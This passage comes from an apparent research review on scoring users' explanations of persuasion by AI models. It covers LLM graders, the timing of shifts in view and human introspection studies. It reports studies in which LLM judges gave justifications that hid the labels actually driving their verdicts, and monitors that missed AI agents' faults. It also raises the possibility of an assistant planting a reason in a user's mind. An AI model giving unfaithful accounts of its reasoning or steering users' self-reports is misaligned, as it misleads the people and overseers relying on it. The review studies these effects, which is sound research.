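Most importantly, the studies tested different kinds of overlap. In the search experiments, researchers planted words that didn't contain an answer, whereas shared words in the law exam usually came with correct reasoning. No study has varied the model, the rubric and the kind of overlap separately. A designer could do that fairly easily by giving the five sentences above to a small and a large model, each with a vague and a detailed rubric.

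### Grading what students write

Researchers have tested frontier models more as graders of student answers. Grading a student's answer is like scoring a user's explanation because the grader has to find the right content in someone's own words, but the standard is usually a marking scheme instead of a conversation.

These graders do well on overall agreement. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, two people marked the exams of 570 students, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best of 171 combinations of model and prompt had an average error of 1.64 points, but an unlucky choice can do much worse, as the results for the strict introduction show.

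Shorter explanations are closer to what a matching score would grade. In *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, Feser and Tschisgale (2026) used 116 answers by German ninth-graders, averaging 35 words. The students explained why an astronaut in space can't hear a shouting colleague until their helmets touch. Sound can't travel through empty space, but it can pass through the helmets. An expert graded each answer as scientifically inconsistent, partly consistent or consistent, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini received the same grading scheme.

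GPT-4.1 matched the expert's grade in 72.5% of runs and GPT-5-mini in 74.4%. Both models were more often too strict than too generous, unlike the judges of search results. GPT-4.1 graded too low in 23.0% of runs and too high in 4.5%.

The expert had also rated how precise and well constructed the language was, ignoring spelling. Feser and Tschisgale tested eleven automatic scorers, the two language models and nine classifiers that work on sentence vectors. With all eleven, students who wrote less well were more likely to receive a lower grade than the expert had given them for the same physics. A drop of one point on the five-point language scale went with 1.3 to 3.9 times higher odds of this. The link was statistically significant for only five scorers, but it would be surprising for all eleven to point the same way by chance if there were nothing in it. (They did all grade the same 116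 answers, so they aren't independent.)

A user who understood A1 but expresses it clumsily may therefore lose credit that a user who pastes the sentence keeps.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found that language had a much smaller effect. They work for the company that runs the test they studied, in which students say how they would handle situations such as a quarrel in a project team. GPT-5 models identify features of each answer, and a simple statistical formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. When another model rewrote 545 answers in very simple language, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.89. Random typing errors made little difference until they affected about a third of the characters.

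The results of the two studies can both be right. The rewritten answers used short words and sentences but stayed clear, while students who struggle with language often leave the reader unsure what they mean. If that difference explains the results, a judge should correctly score a plain, accurate paraphrase of A1 but may misjudge a vague one.

The same study includes the closest thing to a test of copying from a source. Walsh and Ivan padded each answer with text that rephrased the scenario, which made the average answer 77% longer but didn't change the scores. Adding a second copy of the student's own answer lowered the scores slightly. So the system didn't reward repeated material, but it always had the student's real answer to grade. A user who only pastes A1 gives the judge nothing but the copy. There seems to be no published test of a frontier model grading explanations against a source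 text that some of the writers copied word for word.

Walsh and Ivan also ran a form of shuffled control, pairing each answer with the wrong question. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69, but only to 2.38 when the wrong question tested the same skill as the right one, such as collaboration. They regard these penalties as appropriate. But the lowest possible score is 1, so the mismatched answers kept about a third of their points above the minimum overall, and nearly two thirds when the skill was the same. That may be acceptable in a test of general skills, where a sensible remark about teamwork fits many situations, but it would be a serious fault in a score of whether stated reasons match the arguments in a conversation.

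### Whether the judge's justification reveals the cause of its grade

Many prompts ask the judge to justify its grade, but *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) gives reason to doubt that these justifications would reveal a reliance on wording. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choosing one text from each pair and briefly explaining the choice. The prompt labelled each text, for example as written in 2025 or in 1950, and the researchers then swapped the labels.

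GPT-4o's choices between answers changed with labels that should have made no difference. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Labeling one answer as the work of a human expert and the other as from an unknown source shifted its choices by 18 percentage points. Gemini was usually less sensitive, although its choices between stories shifted by 22 points depending on which was labeled as written by a person and which by a language model.

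The justifications gave reasons such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned the labels. If the labels changed as many verdicts as the swaps suggest, honest justifications would have mentioned them at least sometimes. They would not be expected to do so every time, because many verdicts would have been the same without the labels, and the prompt for the question-and-answer pairs had told the judge to consider correctness and clarity.

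Marioriyad and colleagues tested labels, not copied wording, so a judge might be more likely to report that copied wording affected its grade, but designers still shouldn't rely on that. They can easily remove labels, since a judge doesn't need the user's name or expert status to grade an explanation. They can't remove the wording, but they can measure its effect by comparing the grades for COPY and a faithful rewording of A1.

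## Studies of timing: which turn changed the view, and reasons that arrive late

None of the scorers described so far uses the order of the conversation. Each compares a reason with everything the assistant said and keeps the best match, even if the argument came after the user had already conceded. The nuclear example has six turns:

| Turn | Speaker | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Expanding nuclear power is too dangerous |
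| 2 | Assistant | A1, deaths from coal and nuclear power |
| 3 | User | Asks about waste |
| 4 | Assistant | A2, a year's waste fits in a few casks |
| 5 | User | "I think I was wrong" |
| 6 | Assistant | A3, reactors run at night and in still weather |

LATE repeats A3 word for word, so its best match is 1 and it gets full credit. But the user conceded at turn 5, before A3 appeared at turn 6, so the score will mislead a designer who takes it as a sign of what persuaded the user.

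### Admitting only earlier arguments

The obvious repair is to compare reasons only with arguments made before the shift point, s. If t(a) is the turn in which an argument first appears, the score becomes

share found before the shift = (1 / number of reasons) × Σ over r of [ max over a with t(a) < s of m(r, a) ]

Here s is 5, so A1 and A2 count and A3 doesn't. An ideal matcher would give these results:

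| Explanation | Whole transcript | Before the shift |
|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 1 |
| REVERSED | 0 | 0 |
| PARAPHRASE | 1 | 1 |
| LATE | 1 | 0 |
| OUTSIDE | 0 | 0 |

A user who gives both COPY and LATE as reasons drops from 1 to 0.5.

The new rule scores both LATE and OUTSIDE as zero, although the user in LATE accurately reports something the assistant said and the user in OUTSIDE mentions a sister. Keeping both columns distinguishes the two cases. When every match is either 0 or 1, the first column minus the second is the share of reasons that are late, which is 1 for LATE and 0 for OUTSIDE.

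### Where the cut-off goes wrong

If A1 had already convinced the user at turn 2, the rule would still use turn 5 and admit A2. If the user then cited A2, they would get full credit for an argument made after their view had changed.

The opposite mistake is to penalize an honest user. "I think I was wrong" may be politeness or a partial concession. Perhaps the user still doubted that the country needed reactors at all until A3 persuaded them. LATE would then be their most accurate explanation, but the rule would score it 0. A zero from the cut-off is therefore weaker evidence than a zero from the matcher. It shows that the argument came after the concession, but the user may still have been making up their mind at that point.

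Many users will not mention a change of view until someone asks them to explain it. The program then has no shift point, and the only fair default is to admit every argument, so the rule has no effect.

Closing recaps can also make a program reject a reason as late when it isn't. Suppose the assistant had ended the conversation by restating A1: "For the same energy, burning coal costs many more lives than splitting atoms." The user copies this sentence into the explanation. The reason isn't late, because the argument first appeared at turn 2. But a program that finds the best match in the whole transcript and then checks its turn will pick the recap at turn 6 and reject the reason.

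Deleting everything after turn 5 only partly solves this, because it also deletes the wording that the user copied. Of the seven content words in the user's sentence (energy, burning, coal, costs, lives, splitting and atoms), only "coal" appears in A1, so the share of words reused falls from 1 to about 0.14. The cut-off therefore needs a checker or judge that handles paraphrase, which should still find the match.

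A match after a recap is also weaker evidence of memory, since the user may be able to repeat A1 only because it was the last thing on the screen. A well-designed program would therefore record turn 2 as the source of the argument and turn 6 as the source of the wording.

### Predicting the message that changes a mind

Applying the cut-off automatically requires finding the shift point, and a designer would also like to know which argument caused the shift. In *What makes you change your mind?*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2022) tried to predict which message caused it when groups solved a puzzle. Groups of two to five people saw four cards and had to choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the vowel and the even number, but the right answer is the vowel and the odd number. Participants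 answered alone, then discussed the puzzle in a group chat.

The puzzle suits this purpose because people state their answers as they go, so changes of mind are visible in the dialogue. In 50 annotated dialogues, the researchers counted a change whenever someone proposed a solution that differed from their previous one, and found 262 changes. For each change, they labelled the last message from another person as the cause.

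That label assumes that the last message before a change caused it, and participants had no chance to confirm or correct this. In a dialogue in the paper's appendix, the labelled causes include "What did you guys say was the answer?" and "yeah makes sense". Neither gives anyone a reason to change an answer. Applied to the nuclear conversation, the rule would name A2 as the cause even if A1 had caused the change. Predicting these labels perfectly would require identifying which message comes just before a change, not what persuades people.

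Predicting even these labels proved hard. The text models received the two latest messages and predicted whether a change of mind would come next. Karadzhov and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how precision drops as a model flags more messages in order to miss fewer. A perfect model scores 1. These are the areas when all messages are pooled (the "micro" average):

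| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Mark every message as a cause | 0.07 |
| Position in the dialogue only | 0.17 |
| Word counts | 0.19 |
| Best text model | 0.23 |
| Best text model, plus position and the group's progress | 0.25 |

The best combination had precision and recall of 0.30 at the setting where the two are equal, so seven in ten of the messages it flagged were wrong, and it missed seven in ten of the labelled causes. The scoring was fairly lenient, since it counted a prediction one message too early as correct.

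The size of the improvement is uncertain. The results table gives a score of 0.07 for marking every message, but the paper's introduction gives about 0.18. The annotated dialogues contain about five changes each, and dialogues in the full collection average 28 messages, so a simple count would give about 0.19. The lower figure may come from how the paper groups neighbouring messages. If the higher figure is the better comparison, the best model scored only about 0.07 above marking every message, a method that ignores the conversation.

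A scorer has an advantage over these models because it has the complete transcript, including any "I think I was wrong", whereas Karadzhov and colleagues made their models predict each change before it appeared. They expected detection after the fact to be easier, because a model can use signs of agreement. The complete transcript would help a scorer identify when the view changed, but not which earlier argument changed it.

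Signs of agreement can mislead too. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations. The probes estimated after each turn whether a persuader was succeeding. In one conversation about giving to charity, the estimate dropped sharply when the person refused to donate, then rose again when the two said goodbye and one wrote "Have a nice day!" A program that made this mistake would place the shift point at the farewell and treat every earlier argument as a possible reason for the shift.

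The same study suggests that a designer shouldn't test a cut-off only on model-written dialogues. In conversations between two GPT models, the signs of persuasion gathered in the last one or two turns. In conversations between people, which averaged 20 turns, the outcome was easiest to predict around the middle. Late arguments would be rare in the first kind of data and common in the second, so the rule could look harmless in testing and then reject many reasons from real users. (The turn at which a classifier best predicts an outcome isn't necessarily the turn at which the person decided, but the difference between the two kinds of dialogue is large.)

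### Asking for a rating after every message

A more direct way to find out when a view changed is to ask the user repeatedly. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people in the US discuss a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", with GPT-5. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the model's messages, and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. The study has 255 conversations, each with a different person, and most had four turns.

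The researchers sorted 84 of the rating sequences into two groups by their shape. In one group of 44, people ended on average about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other group of 40, they ended about 44 points closer, typically after moving a lot early on and then partly moving back. Moore and colleagues note that the total amount of movement largely determines which group a sequence falls into, so the finer pattern within the second group needs more data.

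If this early movement is typical, an assistant that keeps arguing after the second message will make many of its arguments after most of the change has happened. About half of users may not change their view at all, so there would be no shift to place at a particular turn.

Suppose a scorer has such ratings for the nuclear example, and the user rates their support for expansion at 20 before the conversation, 55 after A1, 60 after A2 and 58 after A3. Most of the change came with A1, three turns before the user said "I think I was wrong". The ratings therefore strengthen the support for COPY as a reason and weaken it for LATE.

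The designer still has to define a shift. If it means a move of at least 10 points, the shift came with A1, and a strict cut-off would exclude A2. If it means a total move of 40 points, the shift came with A2. A single cut-off loses information either way. It would be better to report the change in rating for each argument (+35 for A1, +5 for A2 and −2 for A3) next to the match. A user who cites A2 would then get a full match and a note that their rating hardly moved when they read it.

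A rating after each message can't separate the effects of arguments made in the same message. If the assistant had made A1 and A2 together, the user's rating would have changed once, and the program couldn't determine how much of the change came from each.

A change of view also doesn't have to come from an argument. In Sasaki and Inaba's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people in Japan talked to an AI that encouraged healthy eating. In some versions, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and was sceptical at first. When Yuu was persuaded at the third of five turns, participants' acceptance rose at that point. Their attitudes also changed more than when Yuu stayed unconvinced. Since the researchers varied Yuu's behaviour between groups, Yuu's agreement probably had an effect. A scorer that used only timing would attribute the rise to whatever the persuader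 argued at turn three.

### Estimating the ratings with a model

Most real conversations contain no ratings, so a designer might want a model to estimate them. Moore and colleagues built such a model from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of others. For the claim about social media, a linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each persuasive message into claims and estimates which beliefs each claim affects and in which direction. The network then updates its probabilities, and the language model writes the simulated person's reply.

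GPT-5.4, a language model, rated how human the conversations and belief ratings looked on a scale from 0 to 100. The network scored 81.3, real people 80.0, and an ordinary language model playing the same role 64.7. In a separate test, the researchers gave each simulator a real person's starting beliefs, then compared its final beliefs and how they had changed with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for the ordinary model, and 0.151 when one real person was compared with another.

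The gaps are tiny, and Moore and colleagues treat them as a pilot result. The errors also measure only where people ended up and how far they moved overall, so they don't show whether the network moved at the same message as the person, which a scorer would need to measure.

An ordinary language model seems a poor substitute for the network. In one run on internet censorship, the simulated person's belief moved from 0.03 to 0.92 when the persuader only repeated a one-sentence verdict on the claim, but hardly moved when GPT-5 gave real arguments. The network's belief generally moved less in response to repetition than to real arguments.

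### Does asking change the answer?

Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can alter behaviour and may encourage people to keep their ratings stable. This could explain part of the pattern they found. Someone who has just reported a large change may be reluctant to report another, so their ratings might level off after the second message even if later arguments still had some influence.

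In the control group, nine people rated a claim repeatedly while discussing something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. Their views moved less than those of people who discussed the claim itself, so repeated questions alone don't produce the whole shift. But the comparison doesn't show whether the questions change how people respond to arguments, because both groups answered them.

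The timing of a single rating could also affect the results. Costello and colleagues originally asked people to explain the evidence for their conspiracy belief before rating it. Spelling out the evidence might temporarily raise the first rating and exaggerate the later fall, so they added a version in which people gave the rating first. A study of turn-by-turn ratings could run a similar check by asking a random half of participants for a rating after every message and the other half only at the beginning and end. If both halves changed their views equally, the extra questions probably did little to distort the results.

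The explanations need the same comparison. Reporting a jump from 20 to 55 just after A1 gives a user a strong hint about which argument to cite later. Explanations may therefore be more accurate in rated conversations than in ordinary ones, and a scorer tested on rated conversations could do worse on ordinary ones.

### Asking a model which argument worked

Instead of asking the user, a designer could ask a language model which of the assistant's arguments would have persuaded the user. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* suggests that the answers would be little better than guesses. The study took 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The study had eight models play the original poster and decide, for each reply separately, whether it had changed their view.

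The models' agreement with the posters' real decisions ranged from a kappa of 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, the strongest. Exactly half the replies had earned a delta, so the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models agreed with one another more than with people, so a vote among several models wouldn't help much.

The models' errors tended to come from favouring replies that stayed close to the post's topic. People were more likely to give a delta when the reply used different vocabulary from the post (odds ratio 1.15, where 1 means no effect), while the models showed the opposite effect (0.91). In the nuclear conversation, the user starts with a worry about danger. A1 addresses that worry directly, while A3 introduces a benefit the user hadn't mentioned. A model might therefore name A1 as the persuasive argument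 even if A3 changed the user's view.

The wording of the task also had a large effect. When the prompt asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more reluctant to say that a view had changed. When playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted 38% of all replies and wrongly rejected 8%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted 9% and wrongly rejected 38%. A scorer is also an observer, so when asked what caused a change of view, it is likely to miss many real causes.

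Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. The study used only deltas that posters gave directly to a first reply, so a reply that persuaded someone after further discussion counts as unsuccessful. Models were poor at predicting which single reply changed a stranger's mind, but the setting included no conversation, and they might do better with a full transcript that shows the user's reactions. Even then, a matching score would not need this prediction, because it only has to find the argument the user cites.

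### How repeated wording fades with distance

An overlap measure may favour late reasons even without a recap, because people tend to repeat what they have just heard. In *Attribution and Alignment*, Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues (2023) measured such repetition by comparing each turn with the nine before it. They used two collections of recorded conversations, one of telephone calls about a set topic and one of people guiding a partner along a route on a map.

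Reuse of shared phrases, meaning sequences of at least two words, fell as the turns got further apart, but reuse of single words didn't. Phrase reuse fell faster when one speaker was repeating the other. For each additional turn of distance, there were about 0.1 fewer repeated phrases per 100 words. That is a small number, but the averages were only 0.4 per 100 words in the telephone calls and 2.4 in the map task.

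Because of this difference, BLEU, which counts runs of up to four words, would probably give higher scores to reasons based on the assistant's final message. A plain count of shared words should favor those reasons less. Within individual comments on r/ChangeMyView, words nearer the end also seem to reappear more often in explanations.

These figures are only limited evidence about explanations. The conversations were spoken, while a chat user can often scroll up and copy from any turn. The decline also appeared within windows of ten turns, whereas earlier research on the telephone calls found no such decline over whole conversations. Molnar and colleagues suggest that some phrases may return in several short bursts. A designer could measure the effect directly by having the assistant present the same arguments in a random order and comparing how often users reuse wording from each position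 in the order.

### Where in the transcript a judge finds the argument

Distance might also affect the scorer, because a language-model judge has to find the right argument in a long transcript. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models used information in the middle of long prompts less and did best when the key evidence came first. If judges do the same, a user who cites an argument from the middle of a long conversation could get the same zero as OUTSIDE.

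Recent studies of position bias mostly test the order in which a judge sees two competing texts, rather than the position of material within a transcript, and their results conflict. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges on average favoured the first text on all five criteria. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second. Of its 908 verdicts that depended on the order, it chose the second text in both orders in 794. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such verdicts, and fewer than half of these consistently favoured the second text. Designers can't infer from these tests whether a judge will favour early or late material in a transcript, but they can expect models to differ.

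Studies of judges that read conversations are closer to the task. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge caught fewer faults when recognising them required more context, from one turn up to the whole session. A judge can spot a made-up statistic in a single message, but it has to compare turns to notice that an agent acted on an outdated proposal. Recognising a late reason also requires comparing turns, because A3 is a good argument and "I think I was wrong" is an ordinary concession, and only their order makes LATE a late reason. However, part of the judge's difficulty came from its instructions, which had it score turns one at a time.

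In *CompliBench* (2026), judges checked whether customer-service agents had followed their guidelines. When they missed a violation, 70% of the time it was because they had matched the agent's behaviour to the wrong guideline or the wrong stage of the conversation. A judge that makes the same mistake with explanations might attribute COPY to a closing recap instead of to A1, and so call it late.

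Length alone can reduce models' accuracy too. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on keeping track of changing information over 100 turns. With the full history in the prompt, accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns, although the questions didn't get harder. Accuracy held up when a checked summary of the current state replaced the history. These models were solving problems rather than grading, but the result suggests giving a judge a numbered list of the assistant's arguments instead of the raw transcript. Someone would have to check the list, because a missing argument would make a user's honest reason look invented.

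Longer conversations don't always make detection worse. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes a detector that works on a model's internal activations and had an F1 of 0.91 for conversations of six or more turns, compared with 0.85 for those of three or fewer. Six turns is still short, and this detector isn't a prompted judge, so a designer would still need to test the effect of length.

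A program can check the order of events instead of leaving that to the judge. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system for checking claims about recorded events. Any claim that one event came before another must cite exactly two events, or the system rejects it without further checking. Where possible, ordinary code then tests the claim before the system uses a language model. To apply this to a user's explanation, the judge would cite the turn where the assistant first made the argument and the turn where the user conceded, and the program would compare the turn numbers.

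The judge could still cite the recap instead of the first appearance. Two passes would prevent this. In the first pass, the judge receives only the arguments made before the shift point and matches as many reasons as it can. In the second, it receives the later arguments and only the reasons still unmatched. COPY matches A1 in the first pass, even if the assistant repeats it later. LATE matches A3 in the second pass, and the program marks it as late. OUTSIDE matches nothing in either pass.

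None of these studies tested whether moving a single argument within a transcript changed the judge's grade. A designer could do this by placing A1 near the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical conversations, always before the user's concession, and scoring COPY and PARAPHRASE against each version. Each grade should stay the same wherever A1 appears. If PARAPHRASE loses its match when A1 is in the middle but COPY keeps it, the judge is probably relying on the exact words to find A1.

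## Experiments on whether people know why they changed their minds

Even when a scorer correctly matches a user's stated reason to an argument in the conversation, the user may be wrong that the argument changed their mind. They may have been wavering for months, or liked the assistant's calm tone, and named that argument only because it was the best reason they could think of when asked.

Psychologists have studied this problem since at least the 1930s. They usually change one thing that might influence people, measure whether it did, and ask them what influenced them.

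### Reasons that sound right

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against trusting people's answers. In one of its experiments, 152 psychology students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the whole extract, while others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a passage describing the baby, or without either. They all rated its emotional impact. The researchers then showed them the two passages and asked how each had affected that impact, or would have affected it if it had been included.

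Removing the passages made no detectable difference. The average ratings with and without each passage differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. But 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their reactions by judging which causes are plausible, using ideas they share with the people around them, rather than by observing what influenced them. A filthy crib, for example, is a plausible reason to find a story upsetting. On this view, people's reports are correct when the real cause happens to be plausible and easy to remember.

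The experiment has two weaknesses. The students may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. The crib passage may also have affected the students who read it, even though the drowning alone upset the other students just as much.

An older experiment, published by Norman Maier in 1931, shows people crediting the wrong cause. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Maier had first given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord hadn't. Similarly, a user might credit a vivid argument that had no effect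 and overlook a plainer one that changed their mind.

People can even fail to notice that their opinion has changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, who asked high school students about 30 issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. One to two weeks later, groups of three students who agreed about busing discussed it with a fourth, who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. When asked to recall their original opinion, they on average remembered opposing it, even though they knew the researchers would check. No student said the discussion had changed their position.

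A scorer that collects reasons only when users report a change would miss people like these. The designer needs to get a rating before the conversation, because users may later misremember their starting view.

### Comparing users with outsiders

If people only infer plausible causes, an outsider should explain their judgments as well as they do. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women judged the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgments. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

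For judgments of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much the readers liked the applicant and how sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, so both groups could get that right without introspection. Critics later objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the data found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own reasoning.

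Comparing users' explanations with outsiders' guesses is still useful for a designer. Other people could read the nuclear conversation without seeing the user's explanation and guess which argument changed the user's view. If their guesses predict the effects of the arguments as well as users' explanations do, the explanations add no information about what changed users' minds. The explanations would still show which arguments users remember and accept.

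### When people's reports are better

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can reliably report what they were paying attention to if someone asks them about it soon enough. After a delay, or in response to a vague question, people often fill gaps in their memory by inference. The studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed included some questions that nobody could have answered from memory. For example, students who read the extract without the crib passage could not use memory to say how that passage would have affected them.

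"Why did you change your mind?" has a similar problem, because to answer it fully, users would have to know what would have happened without A1. They might remember the answer to "What were you thinking when you read the assistant's last message?", but the designer would have to ask straight after the message, and asking then could affect the rest of the conversation.

Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people gave reasons consistent with where they had put the cards on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. Sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than changing an opinion, so this shows how well people can report their reasons under good conditions. They also point out that everyone in Maier's experiment who described reaching the solution in more than one step remembered the hint, while those who did not remember it said the idea had come all at once.

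They also quote an older observation that such reports are more reliable in what they include than in what they leave out. So if a user doesn't mention A1, that is weak evidence that the user never thought about it.

In their 2014 review *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks criticise another of the 1977 experiments. Fifty-two shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row, and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it mattered. But people usually look from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last, they will end up with the rightmost pair while thinking only about quality. They would then be truthful in giving quality as their reason, and position would matter only because it set the order in which they looked.

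The same distinction applies to arguments. A1 might make a user realise that they had been thinking only about rare disasters. If they write "I'd been picturing Chernobyl", they may be reporting the thought that directly changed their view. A1 prompted that thought, but the user's answer would get a matching score of zero because the assistant never mentioned Chernobyl.

Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence for unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they review. They also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could. But Sher and Winkielman (2014) argue that the review understates the evidence for unconscious influences, and McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) warn readers not to conclude that there are none.

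*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence in favour of self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices and correlated them with the reports for each person. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

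Many participants had an easy task, because they chose homes by a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests they weren't just guessing from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes into a decision.

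These results make it hard to argue that people generally don't know their reasons. But the participants had made 100 similar choices and then received a list of every attribute that could have mattered. A user usually changes their mind about an issue like nuclear power once, and the causes may include things no list would contain, such as the assistant's tone.

### Defending a choice that someone else made

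In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for another and ask why they chose it. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of 15 trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one.

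Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, or at most 26% counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In most of the other trials, people explained why they preferred a face they hadn't chosen, and some mentioned features that the face they had chosen didn't have.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people about political issues, then secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite side. Participants corrected only about half of these changes. Their attitudes later shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there after a week. It was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the results.

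Something similar might happen if an assistant ended a conversation with "So the comparison with coal is what changed your mind." The user might accept this and explain it fluently, even if argument A2 had persuaded them. The scorer would then find a perfect match for a reason the assistant had suggested.

The parallel is limited because the researchers deceived people about their own answers, whereas an assistant presents its arguments openly. A user who reads A1, considers it and adopts it has gained a real reason for their view, even if something else first changed their mind. Designers therefore can't use the detection rates to estimate how often users give false reasons. But the political experiments suggest that giving arguments for a view can strengthen it, so explaining a change of mind may cause part of that change.

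### Forgetting where an idea came from

A user may also remember an argument but forget who made it. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants were less likely to identify the source correctly if they had used the chatbot, and they did worst when they had used it for only one of the two steps. Persuasive conversations often divide the steps this way. In the nuclear example, the user raises the subject of waste and the assistant supplies the claim about casks.

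A matching score can handle some of these mistakes. If a user writes "I worked out for myself that coal kills more people", the scorer can still match the claim to A1. The mistake matters more if the form asks users to list only what they learned from the assistant, because a user who thinks A1 was their own idea will leave it out. It would be safer to ask for all their reasons and work out where each one came from using the transcript and what they wrote before the conversation. Users should also forget less if they write their explanation straight after the conversation rather than a week later.

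### Asking for reasons can change the answer

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe et al., 2025) reports a 2024 experiment on whether giving reasons affects opinions. The researchers randomly assigned 2,243 US adults to five groups and asked them about letting undocumented immigrants stay under certain conditions and about raising tariffs. The first group only rated each policy on a seven-point scale. The second gave a rating and then answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The third gave a rating and then had an interview with an AI instructed to ask at most three follow-up questions about their reasons. The fourth had the interview before giving a rating, and the fifth had only the interview.

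Everyone except the interview-only group rated the policies again after some questions about personality and politics. The researchers measured how much further the second rating was from the middle of the scale than the first. This measure runs from −3 to 3, and positive numbers mean more extreme opinions. The table shows the differences from the group that only gave ratings, with 95% intervals in brackets:

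| Group | Immigration | Tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, then a written "why" question | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) |
| Rating, then an AI interview | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) | 0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

Only the group that gave a rating and then had the interview became clearly more polarised on both issues. The effect was small. A difference of 0.064 would result if about 6 in 100 people moved one step further from the middle and nobody else moved.

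The press release *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) attributes the change in opinions to the AI conversation. But the written question had nearly the same estimated effect on views about immigration, so the AI may have added little. Explaining a view may be enough to push some people further in the direction they already leaned.

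People who had the interview first rated the immigration policy 0.35 points more favourably on the seven-point scale than the other groups did, but there was no such effect for tariffs. The AI wasn't supposed to argue for either side, and an automated check found that it pushed back in only about 5% of interviews. Austin and colleagues think even that figure may be too high.

A designer who wants to measure the effect of a conversation should therefore take the final rating before asking for an explanation. If users will give another rating a week later, the designer could ask only a random half of them for an explanation, then compare the two halves to see whether writing it affected their views.

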